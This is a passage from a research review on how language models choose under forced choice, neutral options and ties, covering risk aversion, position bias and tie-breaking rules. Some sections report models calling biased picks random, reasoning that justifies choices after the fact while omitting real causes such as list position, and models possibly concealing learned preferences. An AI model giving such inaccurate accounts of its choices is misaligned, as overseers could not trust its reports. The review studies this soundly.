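Suppose the same chooser is free to decline. It might rank one option above another only when all its utility functions agree. Here x ranks the gamble higher and √x ranks the certain 0.5 higher, so it cannot compare the two. If it has to choose anyway, it needs a rule for such cases, and Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues study the rule "when in doubt, go with certainty". They prove that there is exactly one way to complete the ranking under this rule, and that it values every lottery by the formula above. Forcing the choice therefore turns indecision into what looks like risk aversion. They also prove that the resulting choices cannot be distinguished from those of a cautious person who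 was never undecided.

With this pair of functions, √x gives the lower value for every gamble, so the chooser acts exactly as if it had √x alone, and its caution is hard to distinguish from ordinary concave utility. The theory makes a distinctive prediction only when different functions give the lowest value for different lotteries. In the paper's example, one function is −exp(−0.0002x) and the other is x to the power 0.8. The lower of the two values for an 80% chance of 4,000 is 2,904, so the chooser prefers a sure 3,000. If both chances are cut to a quarter, a 20% chance of 4,000 is worth 535 and a 25% chance of 3,000 is worth 530, so the chooser prefers the larger prize. No single utility function can produce both choices, because cutting both chances to a quarter shrinks the difference in expected utility without changing which lottery is ahead. The chooser preferred the sure 3,000 in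 the first comparison because it was certain, which is called the certainty effect.

The rule is an assumption, since a chooser could just as consistently follow "when in doubt, gamble". The experiments that Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues cite in support document the certainty effect, but they don't show what people do when they can no longer decline. Danan and Ziegelmeyer report that risk aversion is "globally robust" to incomplete preferences, which suggests that people's caution does not come mainly from indecision.

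The theory also doesn't predict which of two exactly tied options a chooser will pick. A chooser with the single function x values both the sure thing and the coin flip from Payne's experiment at 0.5. It has no doubt about how they compare, so the rule for doubtful cases doesn't apply. Adding √x doesn't create doubt, because the sure thing is then at least as good under both functions and better under one. The two lotteries become hard to compare only if the set also contains a function that favours risk, such as x², under which the coin flip is worth about as much as a sure 0.71. Payne's prompt set the value of a change equal to its size, which allows only the function x. This kind of caution could therefore explain the models' choices only if they had also used ways of valuing the outcomes that the prompt ruled out.

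## What models answer when a neutral option is offered or withdrawn

Payne tested GPT-4o and o3 with two instructions, one that let them declare indifference and one that made them choose. Several research groups have made a similar change to questions about human lives and moral values. They disagree about whether forcing a choice reveals a preference that a neutral answer would hide or creates one the model did not have before.

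### Why researchers leave the neutral option out

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used forced choice to map the values of 23 language models. They described two outcomes to each model, asked which it would prefer, and told it to respond with only "A" or "B". The 500 outcomes include "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property".

The models were given no neutral option because forced choice is a common way to get detailed information about preferences. Every answer puts one outcome above another, so enough answers produce a ranking, which would be impossible if a model kept answering "equal".

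The format can still show indifference, but only indirectly. Mazeika and colleagues ask about each pair repeatedly, in both orders, and record how often the model picks each outcome. If a model always answers "A", each outcome gets 50%, which looks like indifference. Position bias therefore cannot be mistaken for a preference, as it could be in Payne's experiment, where the order never changed.

They then fit a model in which the utility of each outcome varies around a mean μ with a standard deviation σ. The probability of choosing x over y is

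P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal (bell-shaped) curve. If both standard deviations are 1, a 50% share means equal average utilities, an 84% share means a gap of about 1.4, and a 98% share means a gap of about 2.8.

The main argument that these answers reflect real preferences is that they are consistent. A model's answers form a cycle if it prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Answers chosen by coin toss would form a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but in the largest models the rate was below 1%. Larger models were also more decisive, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as a sign that the models' preferences are becoming complete.

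A language model whose choices are coherent isn't answering at random, but it could be following a fixed tie-breaking rule. If it always broke ties by choosing the lower-variance option, its preferences would never form a cycle, and the fitted utilities would show a large difference between the options even though it was indifferent between them.

### Restoring the midpoint

Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o ranked human lives by country, valuing lives in the United States below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) suspected that the lack of a neutral option had contributed to this result. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries, presenting every pair in both directions and repeating the comparisons three times. One version used a five-point scale with "No preference"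 in the middle, and the other used a four-point scale without a midpoint.

On the five-point scale, GPT-4o chose the midpoint in every comparison, so all 11 countries scored exactly 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the four-point scale, which has no midpoint, some countries scored higher than others. Khan and colleagues conclude that outputs like these are "largely constructed responses to specific elicitation paradigms" rather than evidence of stable preferences.

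The absence of a "No preference" option explains why a ranking appeared, but not the order of the countries. If GPT-4o had chosen at random when forced, the scores would have stayed close to 0.50. Something made it favour particular countries, even if that influence was too weak to matter when "No preference" was available.

The unanimous neutral answers also have more than one possible explanation. Khan and colleagues note that developers typically fine-tune models to win evaluators' approval, and few evaluators would approve of a model that ranked lives by nationality. A model would choose the midpoint if it had no such ranking, or if it had one but had learned not to express it. Telling these apart would require other evidence, such as the same model's answers before and after fine-tuning.

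In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models which of two values, such as truthfulness and privacy, they ranked higher. They also presented the models with 3,000 dilemmas in which different actions served different values. In some conditions the models had to pick a side, while in others they could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends".

When the models compared values in the abstract and could answer neutrally, they did so in 48.2% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the model. The two neutral answers were "Equal Preference", which expresses indifference, and "Depends", which may mean that the question left out something important or that the model had no general ranking. Qwen-3-8B mostly answered "Depends", and Gemma-3-4B answered "Equal Preference" about 70% of the time.

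Mahajan and colleagues then compared each model's ranking of the values in the abstract with the ranking implied by its choices in the dilemmas. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and about 0 when they are unrelated. LLaMA-3.1-405B scored about 0.2 when it had to choose in both tasks. Its score rose to about 0.7 when it could answer neutrally about abstract values but still had to choose in the dilemmas. Many other models' scores rose too.

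This result gives some support to both views of forced choice. Many of the forced answers about abstract values apparently meant little, since the match improved once models could decline to choose. But the forced answers in the dilemmas agreed fairly well with models' rankings when they were free to decline, which would be surprising if forced choice only created artificial preferences. Pooling thousands of dilemmas may reveal a real order of priorities even if a single forced answer between two closely matched values is unreliable.

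When Mahajan and colleagues allowed neutral answers in both tasks, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. They excluded neutral answers from the rankings, and many models answered so many dilemmas neutrally that few decisive choices remained. The low correlation therefore does not show that the remaining choices contradicted the models' stated values.

### What replaces a neutral answer

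Questions about values have no answer key, so a neutral reply cannot be marked right or wrong. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by giving models an imaginary person's ranking and asking about that person's preferences. If the person ranks a first, with b and c tied behind it, the ranking does not determine whether b is in the top two, because either b or c could take second place.

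Four models answered questions of this kind, with longer rankings. One prompt allowed "yes", "no" and "uncertain". Another asked the model to list the top items and then answer "yes" or "no".

| Model | "Uncertain" offered: uncertain / yes / no | "Uncertain" withdrawn: yes / no |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 63% / 37% / 0% | 90% / 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% / 60% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 30% / 70% / 0% | 90% / 10% |
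| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% / 90% / 10% | 100% / 0% |

GPT-5.2 answered "yes" 90% of the time in the second prompt, whereas it would have done so about 68% of the time if its "uncertain" answers had split evenly. A model can therefore classify a question as having no determinate answer and still strongly favour one answer when it has to choose.

However, the second prompt changed the allowed answers and also required the models to write out the top items first. They included the whole tied group in 90% to 100% of responses, and "yes" follows naturally from a list that contains b. The lean towards "yes" may therefore have come from how the models handled the tie in the list, not from a general tendency to answer "yes".

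Hosseini and colleagues also found that models fill gaps in the same way even when they are not forced to. They asked models which of two bundles a person would prefer when the person's ranking of single items did not decide the matter, such as a bundle of the person's 1st and 10th choices against one of the 2nd and 3rd. The models could say that the question had no answer, but each favoured the bundle with the best single item in at least 80% of responses, usually without mentioning that this rule was an assumption. Because the preferences belonged to someone else, the uniform answers came from a shared convention for supplying missing information and do not show what the models themselves preferred.

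### Stating neutrality without choosing neutrally

A model can also understand that somebody has no preference but fail to act on it. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in models that simulate users. Researchers running these simulations often change one trait in a user's description and attribute any change in behaviour to that trait. This attribution is valid only if the model keeps the user's other preferences the same.

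In one of their tests, the description says that the user likes or dislikes risk, and the model chooses a phone case for the user in vivid tangerine or muted pewter. The cases have the same price, fit and grip. Ren and colleagues varied what the description said about colour:

- in the unspecified condition, it did not mention colour;
- in the directional condition, it gave the user a clear taste, such as a strong preference for muted finishes;
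- in the neutral condition, it said that the user had no consistent leaning in colour.

Ren and colleagues measured how far the model's choice probabilities shifted when they switched the user from risk-seeking to cautious. With two options, the shift is the change in the probability of either one. If a model chose tangerine 80% of the time for a risk-seeking user and 30% of the time for a cautious one, the shift would be 0.5. They counted any shift above 0.15 as a failure. A model that always chose pewter for both kinds of user would pass, because the test did not require it to choose each colour half the time.

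Ren and colleagues ran the main test on five open-weight models, whose exact probabilities they could read, in 477 simulated decision problems called worlds. Besides risk and colour, these problems paired attitudes to waiting with preferences about sound. At most 3.6% of worlds failed when the description gave the user a clear preference, but between 37.7% and 76.3% failed, depending on the model, when it stated that the user had none. They call this difference the neutrality gap.

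The 477 worlds reused only 40 question texts, so the researchers repeated the test on 160 new questions and replaced one of the five models. When the description said the user was neutral, 51% to 81% of the questions still exceeded the threshold. Saying so had practically no effect in Gemma-2-27B, where 79% of questions exceeded the threshold when the description omitted the second preference and 81% did when it said the user was neutral.

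In the 477 worlds where a model failed both with and without the neutral statement, its choices shifted in the same direction in 1,237 of 1,240 cases. The statement did not remove the existing association between risk and colour.

Misunderstanding does not explain most of the failures. Ren and colleagues gave the models the same descriptions and options but asked them to identify the user's preference from the description. In 515 of 800 comparisons on the new questions, a model reported the neutral preference with at least 90% accuracy and still shifted its choice by more than the threshold.

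They also tested whether the problem could distort a study of financial risk. The models chose between a volatile and a stable investment fund for users with no colour preference, and the prompt explained that the brochure colours had been assigned at random. When the volatile fund had the vivid brochure, making the user risk-seeking instead of cautious raised the probability of choosing that fund by 95 percentage points on average. When the colours were swapped, the increase was 69.5 points. Large gaps remained when the funds had equal expected values. The average combines three models with large gaps and two with almost none.

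Payne's forced choices would pass a test of this kind, because the models chose the sure option in both the gain and the loss versions. In both experiments, judging options differs from choosing between them. A model may correctly state that two options are equally good, and something else may still influence which one it chooses.

### Where the influence enters

Ren and colleagues looked inside the models to find out when the unrelated trait affected the choice. As a language model processes each token, a mechanism called attention determines how much weight each earlier token gets and what information passes forward from it.

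The risk description might affect the choice by changing how the model represents "no colour preference", so that the representation already leans towards tangerine before the options appear. Alternatively, the model might represent the statement correctly but draw on the risk description again when it compares the two cases.

To test the early route, the researchers blocked attention from the neutral statement to the risk description, and the average shift rose from 0.33 to 0.40. They then blocked attention to the risk description from the options and the final instruction. This reduced the shift by 72.1% to 87.8%, depending on the model, and brought the average to 0.07. The models still reported the user's neutrality correctly at least 97.7% of the time. Most of the influence therefore occurs when the model compares the options.

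A further intervention showed why a clear taste in colour protects the model's choice from the risk description when stated neutrality does not. Ren and colleagues kept the attention weights from the neutral prompt but replaced the information carried forward with that from a statement of a clear taste. The shift in choice almost disappeared. Changing only the weights had a much smaller and less consistent effect. The model still attends to the risk description when the user has a clear taste, but the taste outweighs it.

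A simplified softmax example shows how this can happen. If two options have equal scores, adding 3 to one raises its probability from 50% to 95%. If the other option already leads by 10, it still has a probability above 99.9% after the same addition. A neutral statement creates no such lead, so a weak association can decide the choice.

Blocking the influence is not a practical remedy, because the same attention connections carry information the model needs. When the researchers blocked all of these connections, the risk description kept only about 3% of its normal effect in questions about risk.

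An explicit tie-breaking rule helped only partly. Ren and colleagues told two models that when options differed only in the neutral attribute, the user took whichever was listed first. The average shifts became smaller, but shifts still exceeded the threshold on 6 to 18 of the 20 questions in each set. The models followed the rule only 62% to 83% of the time.

### When a neutral answer hides a preference

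The obvious remedy is to let the model say that the user is indifferent. Ren and colleagues added "indifferent" and "not enough information" to the possible answers, and the results varied widely across models. The table covers 20 colour questions in which the description declared the user indifferent. Its last column covers separate questions about risk, where the description gave the user a preference, and shows how much of that description's usual effect remained.

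| Model | Shift in forced choice | Shift with neutral answers | Answered "indifferent" | Effect kept on risk questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.37 | below 0.001 | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.97 | 0.26 | 86% | 98% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 62% | 102% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.94 | 0.94 | 21% | 97% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 0.60 | 0.005 | 99.5% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.53 | 0.29 | 77% | 79% |

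Qwen2.5 used the neutral option as intended. Gemma-2 mostly ignored it and continued to match the colour to the user's attitude to risk. OLMo-2 looks as successful as Qwen2.5 on the colour questions, but on the risk questions it also nearly stopped responding to the description of the user's attitude to risk. It probably gave neutral answers there as well, which would wrongly suggest that the user had no preference about risk.

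Hosseini and colleagues found a similar problem in questions with a definite answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered one set of difficult comparisons correctly every time when it could reply freely, but its accuracy fell to 33% when "not enough information to decide" was one of several options. On comparisons that had no answer, the same option brought all four models close to perfect accuracy. A neutral option can thus keep models from giving unfounded answers, but it can also lead them to call a question undecidable when it has an answer.

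These failures concern other people's preferences. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) looked for models' own preferences in choices that were supposed to be random. The researchers first asked models to rate 100 leisure activities from 0 to 100. In separate conversations, they described a group of friends who could not agree on weekend plans, offered two of the activities and asked the model to pick one completely at random.

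GPT-5.5 tended to pick the activities it had rated highly. Across the 100 activities, the correlation between its rating of an activity and how often it picked that activity was 0.82, where 0 would mean no relationship. This figure measures how closely the picks followed the ratings, not the percentage of choices in which GPT-5.5 picked the activity it had rated higher.

Giving GPT-5.5 a source of randomness reduced the bias. With a tool that returned the current time to a fraction of a second, the correlation fell to 0.53. It remained that high because the model often checked the time before deciding which digits would favour which activity. With a tool that tossed a coin, the correlation fell to 0.14, perhaps because assigning heads to the first option is an obvious rule that leaves less room for adjustment.

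Models rarely admitted to the bias, and usually described their picks as random or as their best attempt at randomness. However, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias at their highest reasoning setting, and the bias was generally weaker with more reasoning.

Betley and colleagues considered whether the models were choosing what they thought would be best for the friends. They collected separate ratings of how good each activity would be for the user, and the models' own ratings usually predicted the picks better. But the two sets of ratings were too similar for the researchers to rule out this explanation.

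The activity experiment is the best evidence here that forcing an answer can reveal something that would not otherwise appear in a model's responses. Models rated the activities in a different format that allowed ties, and the ratings still predicted the forced picks. GPT-4o's ranking of countries has no similar support, because it disappeared in the one alternative format that Khan and colleagues tried.

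Payne's experiment also lacks separate ratings, but trained evasion is a less plausible explanation for the neutral answers there than for GPT-4o's answers about human lives. Preferring a sure half point to a coin flip is not controversial, so training is unlikely to have taught models to hide that preference. Indifference was also the correct answer under the prompt's definition of value.

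## What choosing the safe option could mean, and how to tell the explanations apart

If GPT-4o and o3 really judged Payne's lotteries equally good, something other than a preference between them determined their forced choices. Payne suggests an aversion to variance, which is one possible explanation. At least three others predict the same choices, but the explanations' predictions differ if an experimenter improves the gamble, reverses the list or removes the certain option.

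### Four explanations

Each explanation amounts to a rule for choosing from a list of lotteries:

- variance tie-break: take the lottery with the highest expected value and, if several share it, take the one among them with the lowest variance;
- risk aversion: take the lottery with the highest expected utility, where the utility function is strictly concave, such as √x;
- cautious indecision: rank one lottery above another only if every utility function in a set agrees, and take the certain option when they disagree;
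- first option listed: take the lottery with the highest expected value and, if several share it, take the one that comes first in the list.

The trailing coach's preference for the blitz already counts against a cruder rule of taking the first option whatever the payoffs.

A risk-averse chooser ranks the sure thing above the coin flip. A cautiously undecided chooser does not rank them at all, even as equals. Only a chooser following one of the two tie-breaking rules judges them equally good.

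### The variance tie-break as a ranking

Under forced choice, the variance tie-break ranks every pair of lotteries. Whether that ranking fits expected utility theory depends on four axioms from which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived the theory in the 1940s. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, give a modern statement of them. The variance tie-break meets the first two, completeness and transitivity (a ranking without cycles), because it only compares numbers. The other two axioms concern mixtures, which are lotteries whose prizes are other lotteries:

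- independence: a chooser who prefers q to r also prefers a mixture of p and q to a mixture of p and r in the same proportions;
- continuity: if p is at least as good as q, and q is at least as good as r, then some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.

Independence looks doubtful at first, because variances do not simply average when lotteries are mixed. An even mixture of a certain 0 and a certain 1 has a variance of 0.25, although neither ingredient has any. The proof avoids this difficulty by using the second moment, which is the average squared outcome. With E for the expected value and M for the second moment,

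variance = M − E².

When two lotteries have the same expected value, E² is the same for both, so the one with the lower variance is the one with the lower second moment. The tie-break is therefore equivalent to "highest E first, then lowest M". Both E and M are plain averages over outcomes, so they do average when lotteries are mixed. If the shared lottery p has probability α, with α below 1, then

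E(mixture with q) − E(mixture with r) = (1 − α) × (E(q) − E(r)),

and the same equation holds for M. Since 1 − α is positive, mixing shrinks both differences without changing their signs, and a difference of zero stays zero. The ranking is the same before and after mixing, which is what independence requires.

For example, mixing each option, the sure thing and the coin flip, half and half with a certain 10 gives two lotteries with an expected value of 5.25. The variance is 22.5625 for the mixture with the sure thing and 22.6875 for the mixture with the coin flip. The gap has halved from 0.25 to 0.125, but the sure thing's mixture still has the lower variance.

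The variance tie-break violates continuity. It ranks the sure thing above the coin flip and the coin flip above a certain 0, so continuity would require some mixture of the sure thing and the certain 0 to be exactly as good as the coin flip. A mixture that pays 0.5 with probability α, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of 0.5α. If α is 1, the mixture is the sure thing and ranks above the coin flip. If α is any lower, the expected value falls below 0.5 and the mixture ranks below the coin flip, so no value of α produces a tie. For example, a chooser who follows the rule would take the sure 0.5 over the coin flip, but would switch to the coin flip if the chance of getting the 0.5 dropped to 99.9%.

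Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a ranking satisfies all four axioms exactly when some expected utility function represents it. No such function exists for the variance tie-break. In 1954 Melvin Hausner showed that if a ranking satisfies every axiom except continuity, expected utility still represents it, but the utility of each outcome is a list of numbers instead of a single number. The chooser compares these lists in lexicographic order, as a dictionary orders words, moving to the next entry only if the earlier ones are equal. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had briefly considered this idea, according to *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory* (2025).

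For the variance tie-break, the list has two entries:

u(x) = (x, −x²).

Averaging over outcomes gives (0.5, −0.25) for the sure thing, (0.5, −0.5) for the coin flip and (0.5, −1) for the long shot. The first entry is the same for all three options, and the second is highest for the sure thing.

As Shakerinava and colleagues point out, no single score can reproduce a lexicographic order. Each possible expected value would need its own interval on the number line to hold the scores of all the lotteries that share it. Each interval would contain a fraction found in no other interval, which is impossible because there are more possible expected values than fractions.

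Buchanan and Foster's score subtracts β times the second moment from the expected value. On any finite set of questions, if β is small enough, this score gives the same choices as a rule that uses safety only to break ties in expected value. An experiment can therefore show only that a chooser would give up less than some small amount of expected value for safety, not that it follows the tie-break rule exactly.

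The lexicographic ranking may also explain how a chooser could declare indifference and still consistently favor one option. *VNM expected utility theory*, a forum post on interpreting the theory, proposes that indifference in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense might only mean not caring enough to give up any chance of more important outcomes, so a chooser could still have a weaker preference. This would fit Payne's results, but only if the models used "indifferent" to describe a preference that weak.

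### Other ways of comparing risks

Harry Markowitz's theory of portfolio choice, published in 1952, also uses expected value and variance. Among portfolios with the same expected return, his investor prefers the one with the lowest variance, exactly as the tie-break does. The difference is that the investor will also accept a lower expected return in exchange for less variance. A common version of the theory scores each lottery as

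E − λ × variance,

where λ sets how much expected value the investor will pay to remove a unit of variance.

This trade-off can produce strange choices. A ticket that pays 3 half the time and nothing otherwise has an expected value of 1.5 and a variance of 2.25. If λ is 1, its score is −0.75, so the investor would refuse it even as a gift, despite having nothing to lose. A chooser that uses variance only to break ties would accept the ticket, because its expected value is above 0.

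The trade-off also violates independence. Suppose the same investor has a 90% chance of receiving 3 and must choose between nothing and the ticket for the remaining 10% of cases. Choosing nothing leaves a 90% chance of 3, with a score of 2.7 − 0.81 = 1.89. Choosing the ticket raises the chance to 95%, with a score of about 2.85 − 0.43 = 2.42, so the investor now prefers the ticket it refused when the ticket was offered alone.

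Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz proposed a more cautious definition of greater risk in 1970. One lottery is riskier than another with the same expected value if a series of mean-preserving spreads turns the second into the first. This holds exactly when no chooser with a concave utility function prefers the first. The definition leaves many pairs unranked, whereas variance can compare any two lotteries. A lottery that is riskier by this definition always has the higher variance, but the reverse is not always true.

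Payne's three options fall in the same order under both approaches, so his experiment could not have told them apart.

### Improving the gamble

A simple way to separate the four explanations is to offer a choice between a certain 0.5 and a 50% chance of y, then raise y. At y = 1, the expected values are equal. At y = 1.02, the gamble is worth 0.51 on average, and at y = 1.5 it is worth 0.75.

The table includes two degrees of risk aversion. A chooser with the utility function √x switches to the gamble only at y = 2, while one with x^0.9 switches at about y = 1.08. The cautiously undecided chooser has two utility functions, √x and x², which rank the gamble and the safe option differently when y is between about 0.71 and 2.

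| Question | Variance tie-break | Risk aversion, x^0.9 | Risk aversion, √x | Cautious indecision | First option listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = 1, forced, certain option first | Certain | Certain | Certain | Certain | Certain |
| y = 1, forced, gamble first | Certain | Certain | Certain | Certain | Gamble |
| y = 1, neutral option, either order | "Equal" | Certain | Certain | "Cannot rank" | "Equal" |
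| y = 1.02, forced, either order | Gamble | Certain | Certain | Certain | Gamble |
| y = 1.02, neutral option, either order | Gamble | Certain | Certain | "Cannot rank" | Gamble |
| y = 1.5, forced, either order | Gamble | Gamble | Certain | Certain | Gamble |
| y = 1.5, neutral option, either order | Gamble | Gamble | Certain | "Cannot rank" | Gamble |

Payne's forced condition corresponds to the first row, where every explanation predicts the same answer. His free condition corresponds to the third row, and the models said they were indifferent, which matches the two tie-breaking rules. This is weaker evidence against risk aversion than it appears, because the prompt defined value in risk-neutral terms. A model that would otherwise avoid risk could have followed that definition and reported a tie.

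Very mild risk aversion can look like a tie-break. A chooser whose utility is x to the power 0.98 switches to the gamble at about y = 1.014, so it takes the gamble at y = 1.02. Testing smaller improvements would reveal this chooser's risk aversion, but not that of a chooser whose exponent is even closer to 1.

In a stock-trading task in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026), GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5 seemed to choose the safe option as a tie-break. They chose the option with the higher expected value at least 99% of the time in most conditions, and declined the gamble when the expected values were equal. Strongly risk-averse models would also have declined some gambles with the higher expected value.

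Reversing the list (second row) is the only change in the table that distinguishes the two tie-breaking rules. The experimenter would also have to move the labels independently of the options, because a model may tend to choose a particular label rather than a particular position.

In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) show that a model can favour an option because of its label or position. They gave models four meaningless identifiers in changing orders, told them that any choice was acceptable and asked them to pick one. A version of Cohere's Command model picked "RV" in 47 of 48 usable answers, wherever it appeared. Grok 3 picked whichever identifier came first all 50 times. Not all models favour the first option, however. Across 711 combinations of model, task and label set, the model picked the first option more often than an even split would predict in 266 and less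 often in 211.

Another safeguard is to include an option that nobody should want. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) measure risk aversion and 27 other tendencies with three-option questions in which one option is wrong for a reason unrelated to the tendency. A guaranteed 0.4 could serve this purpose here, since a model that chose it could not be comparing payoffs properly. But a model that avoided the bad option could still have position bias. Buchanan and Foster found that position decided none of the choices in which one option was plainly better, but 42% of those between options with equal utility.

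### Is variance the feature at work?

Even if a model chose the sure thing whatever the order of the options, it could be responding to that option's low variance, its worst outcome or its certainty. The three lotteries below all have an expected value of 10 and separate these features.

| Lottery | Variance | Worst outcome | Chance of the likelier outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even bet: 5 or 15, each with a 50% chance | 25 | 5 | 50% |
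| 80% bet: an 80% chance of 12.5, otherwise 0 | 25 | 0 | 80% |
| 90% bet: a 90% chance of 11, otherwise 1 | 9 | 1 | 90% |

A chooser could break the tie in at least four ways: by choosing the option with the lowest variance, the one with the best worst outcome, a certain option if there is one, or the option closest to certain.

| Choice | Lowest variance | Best worst outcome | Certain option only | Nearest to certain |
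|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even bet or 90% bet | 90% bet | Even bet | No verdict | 90% bet |
| Even bet or 80% bet | No verdict | Even bet | No verdict | 80% bet |
| 80% bet or 90% bet | 90% bet | 90% bet | No verdict | 90% bet |
| Any of the bets or a certain 10 | Certain 10 | Certain 10 | Certain 10 | Certain 10 |

The last row has the same weakness as Payne's experiment, because every rule leads to the certain option. The most useful comparison is between the even bet and the 90% bet. A chooser who minimises variance takes the 90% bet, despite a 10% chance of getting only 1, while a chooser who maximises the worst outcome takes the even bet, which never yields less than 5.

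Ordinary risk aversion does not settle that comparison. With √x as the utility function, the even bet is worth a certain 9.33 and the 90% bet a certain 9.52. With a logarithmic utility function, the even bet is worth slightly more, 8.66 against 8.65. Because these two concave functions order the two bets differently, Rothschild and Stiglitz's definition leaves the pair unranked. The definition does rank the 80% bet as riskier than the 90% bet, as does every rule in the table that ranks those two.

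The even bet and the 80% bet both have a variance of 25, but most of the 80% bet's variance comes from a small chance of a large shortfall. A model that reliably chose the even bet over the 80% bet, in both orders, would be responding to something besides variance. *Risk Apportionment* (2017) traces the study of this kind of preference to Menezes, Geiss and Tressler, who called it downside risk aversion in 1980. In expected utility theory, it corresponds to a utility function whose third derivative is zero or positive, as it is for √x.

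### Ties settled by search order

Research on puzzles suggests that list order is a plausible explanation. In *Many Solutions, One Answer*, Hou and Tang (2026) gave six open-weight models problems with several correct solutions. In one set of puzzles, five entities are matched one-to-one with five values, and a list of exclusions leaves two, four or six valid arrangements. The prompt stated that any valid arrangement was acceptable. Hou and Tang analysed 32 responses to each puzzle in each condition.

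Each model kept returning the same solution to a puzzle. On puzzles with only two solutions, the more common one made up about 78% to 99% of valid answers, depending on the model, compared with about 57% if the model had picked at random. Any two models also had the same most common solution on 63% to 91% of the puzzles, compared with about 30% expected by chance. The agreement between GPT-4o and o3 in Payne's experiment is therefore less striking, because even models from different developers can share a default that has nothing to do with risk.

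The models could still find the other solutions. When Hou and Tang added facts that left only one solution possible, three models found it 95% to 100% of the time on average, even if they rarely gave it without those facts.

Hou and Tang could often predict the models' favourite solution by imagining a simple search that starts with the entity that has the fewest possible values, tries those values in the order the prompt lists them, and stops at the first complete arrangement. On new puzzles where this search and a search in name order led to different solutions, 42% to 48% of three models' answers matched the first search and only 11% to 16% matched name order. Reversing the order of the values changed the predicted solution, and the share of answers giving the new prediction rose by 42 to 49 percentage points. Telling the models to choose at random hardly varied their answers, while shuffling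 the presentation varied them considerably.

A similar search through Payne's list that kept the first of several options tied for the maximum would choose A₁. If the models were choosing this way, they would pick the long shot when it was listed first.

*Consider, Then Choose* (2026) provides related evidence from models that select from a fixed list. The researchers measured how likely a model thought each option was when it saw that option alone, then shuffled the full list to see when the answer changed. Order mostly affected which of its few top-ranked options the model chose, and changed the answer more often when the model was uncertain. An exact tie between lotteries is the extreme case of this uncertainty.

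However, the default did not always depend on the order of the text. When asked to schedule a meeting, five of Hou and Tang's six models favoured the earliest available time, and shuffling the participants, days and busy periods did not make their answers more varied. Models might treat lotteries similarly, defaulting to the safest option as they did to the earliest time. GPT-4o consistently chose the safe option in Chandramouli and Gernand's gain-worded questions even though the order was randomised, which is some evidence for this.

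Hou and Tang's explanation is also incomplete. In the five models for which they report the figure, the search procedures accounted for 52% to 80% of the fitted answers, and the rest looked like random choice. They use the procedures to describe the models' answers and do not claim that the models search this way internally.

### How far to trust a written reason

In the answer that Payne prints, o3 gives risk rather than the option's position as the reason for its choice, but models sometimes give a plausible reason for a choice that depended on something else.

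Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, describe a case that closely resembles the problem with Payne's experiment. They asked Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning turned on, to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. When *Phineas and Ferb* was first in the list, the model picked it in 30 of 30 responses. The explanation in its reasoning was that the show was a big hit. When they moved the show to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30. The show was equally famous in both versions, so its fame could not explain the difference.

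Karvonen and colleagues selected this example, so it does not show how often this happens. Experiments with planted hints give some idea. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Chen and others that reasoning models mention relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) concludes that written reasoning often justifies an answer after the fact and leaves out the real causes.

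A model may be especially likely to give such justifications when the options are tied, because it has to supply its own reason for choosing. Satla and Nagaraj report examples of a model explaining its choice by reading meaning into a label the prompt had described as meaningless.

Some evidence also suggests that stated reasons can be informative. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models had to tell an original research design from a version with a deliberate flaw. They often found the original when the designs appeared in one order but missed it in the other. The paper reports that the more capable models had identified the flaw in over 86% of these one-order successes, which suggests that they were not right only by luck. Order and a sound reason can therefore both affect an answer. This finding may not carry over to ties, where there is no flaw for the model to find.

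In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to choose items such as flats and refrigerators using random weights for their features, without showing it the weights, and then asked it how much each feature mattered. Its reports had a correlation of 0.54 with the weights its choices implied, and further training on accurate reports raised this to 0.74. The correlation was only 0.10 before the model learned the weights, so the reports were not just guesses about what people usually want. Plunkett and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models fine-tuned to be risk-seeking or risk-averse could report that tendency. However, a correlation of 0.54 still leaves much of the variation in the weights unexplained, and the test did not involve tied options.

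A written reason can also influence a choice without accurately describing what caused it. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) compared answers to the same housing questions with the explanation placed before or after the choice. Gemma 3 12B's choices matched those it made without explanation 98.6% of the time when it chose first, but only 64.7% of the time when it had to explain first. Two other models showed smaller drops.

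Models seem to settle on an answer sometimes before reasoning and sometimes during it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) investigates cases in which the model fixes its answer before it starts reasoning. Hou and Tang found that models settled on answers more gradually in their puzzles. They cut off a model's reasoning at different points, let the model continue 16 times from each, and counted how often it reached its original answer. The typical response reached 90% agreement only after 40% to 80% of the reasoning was complete.

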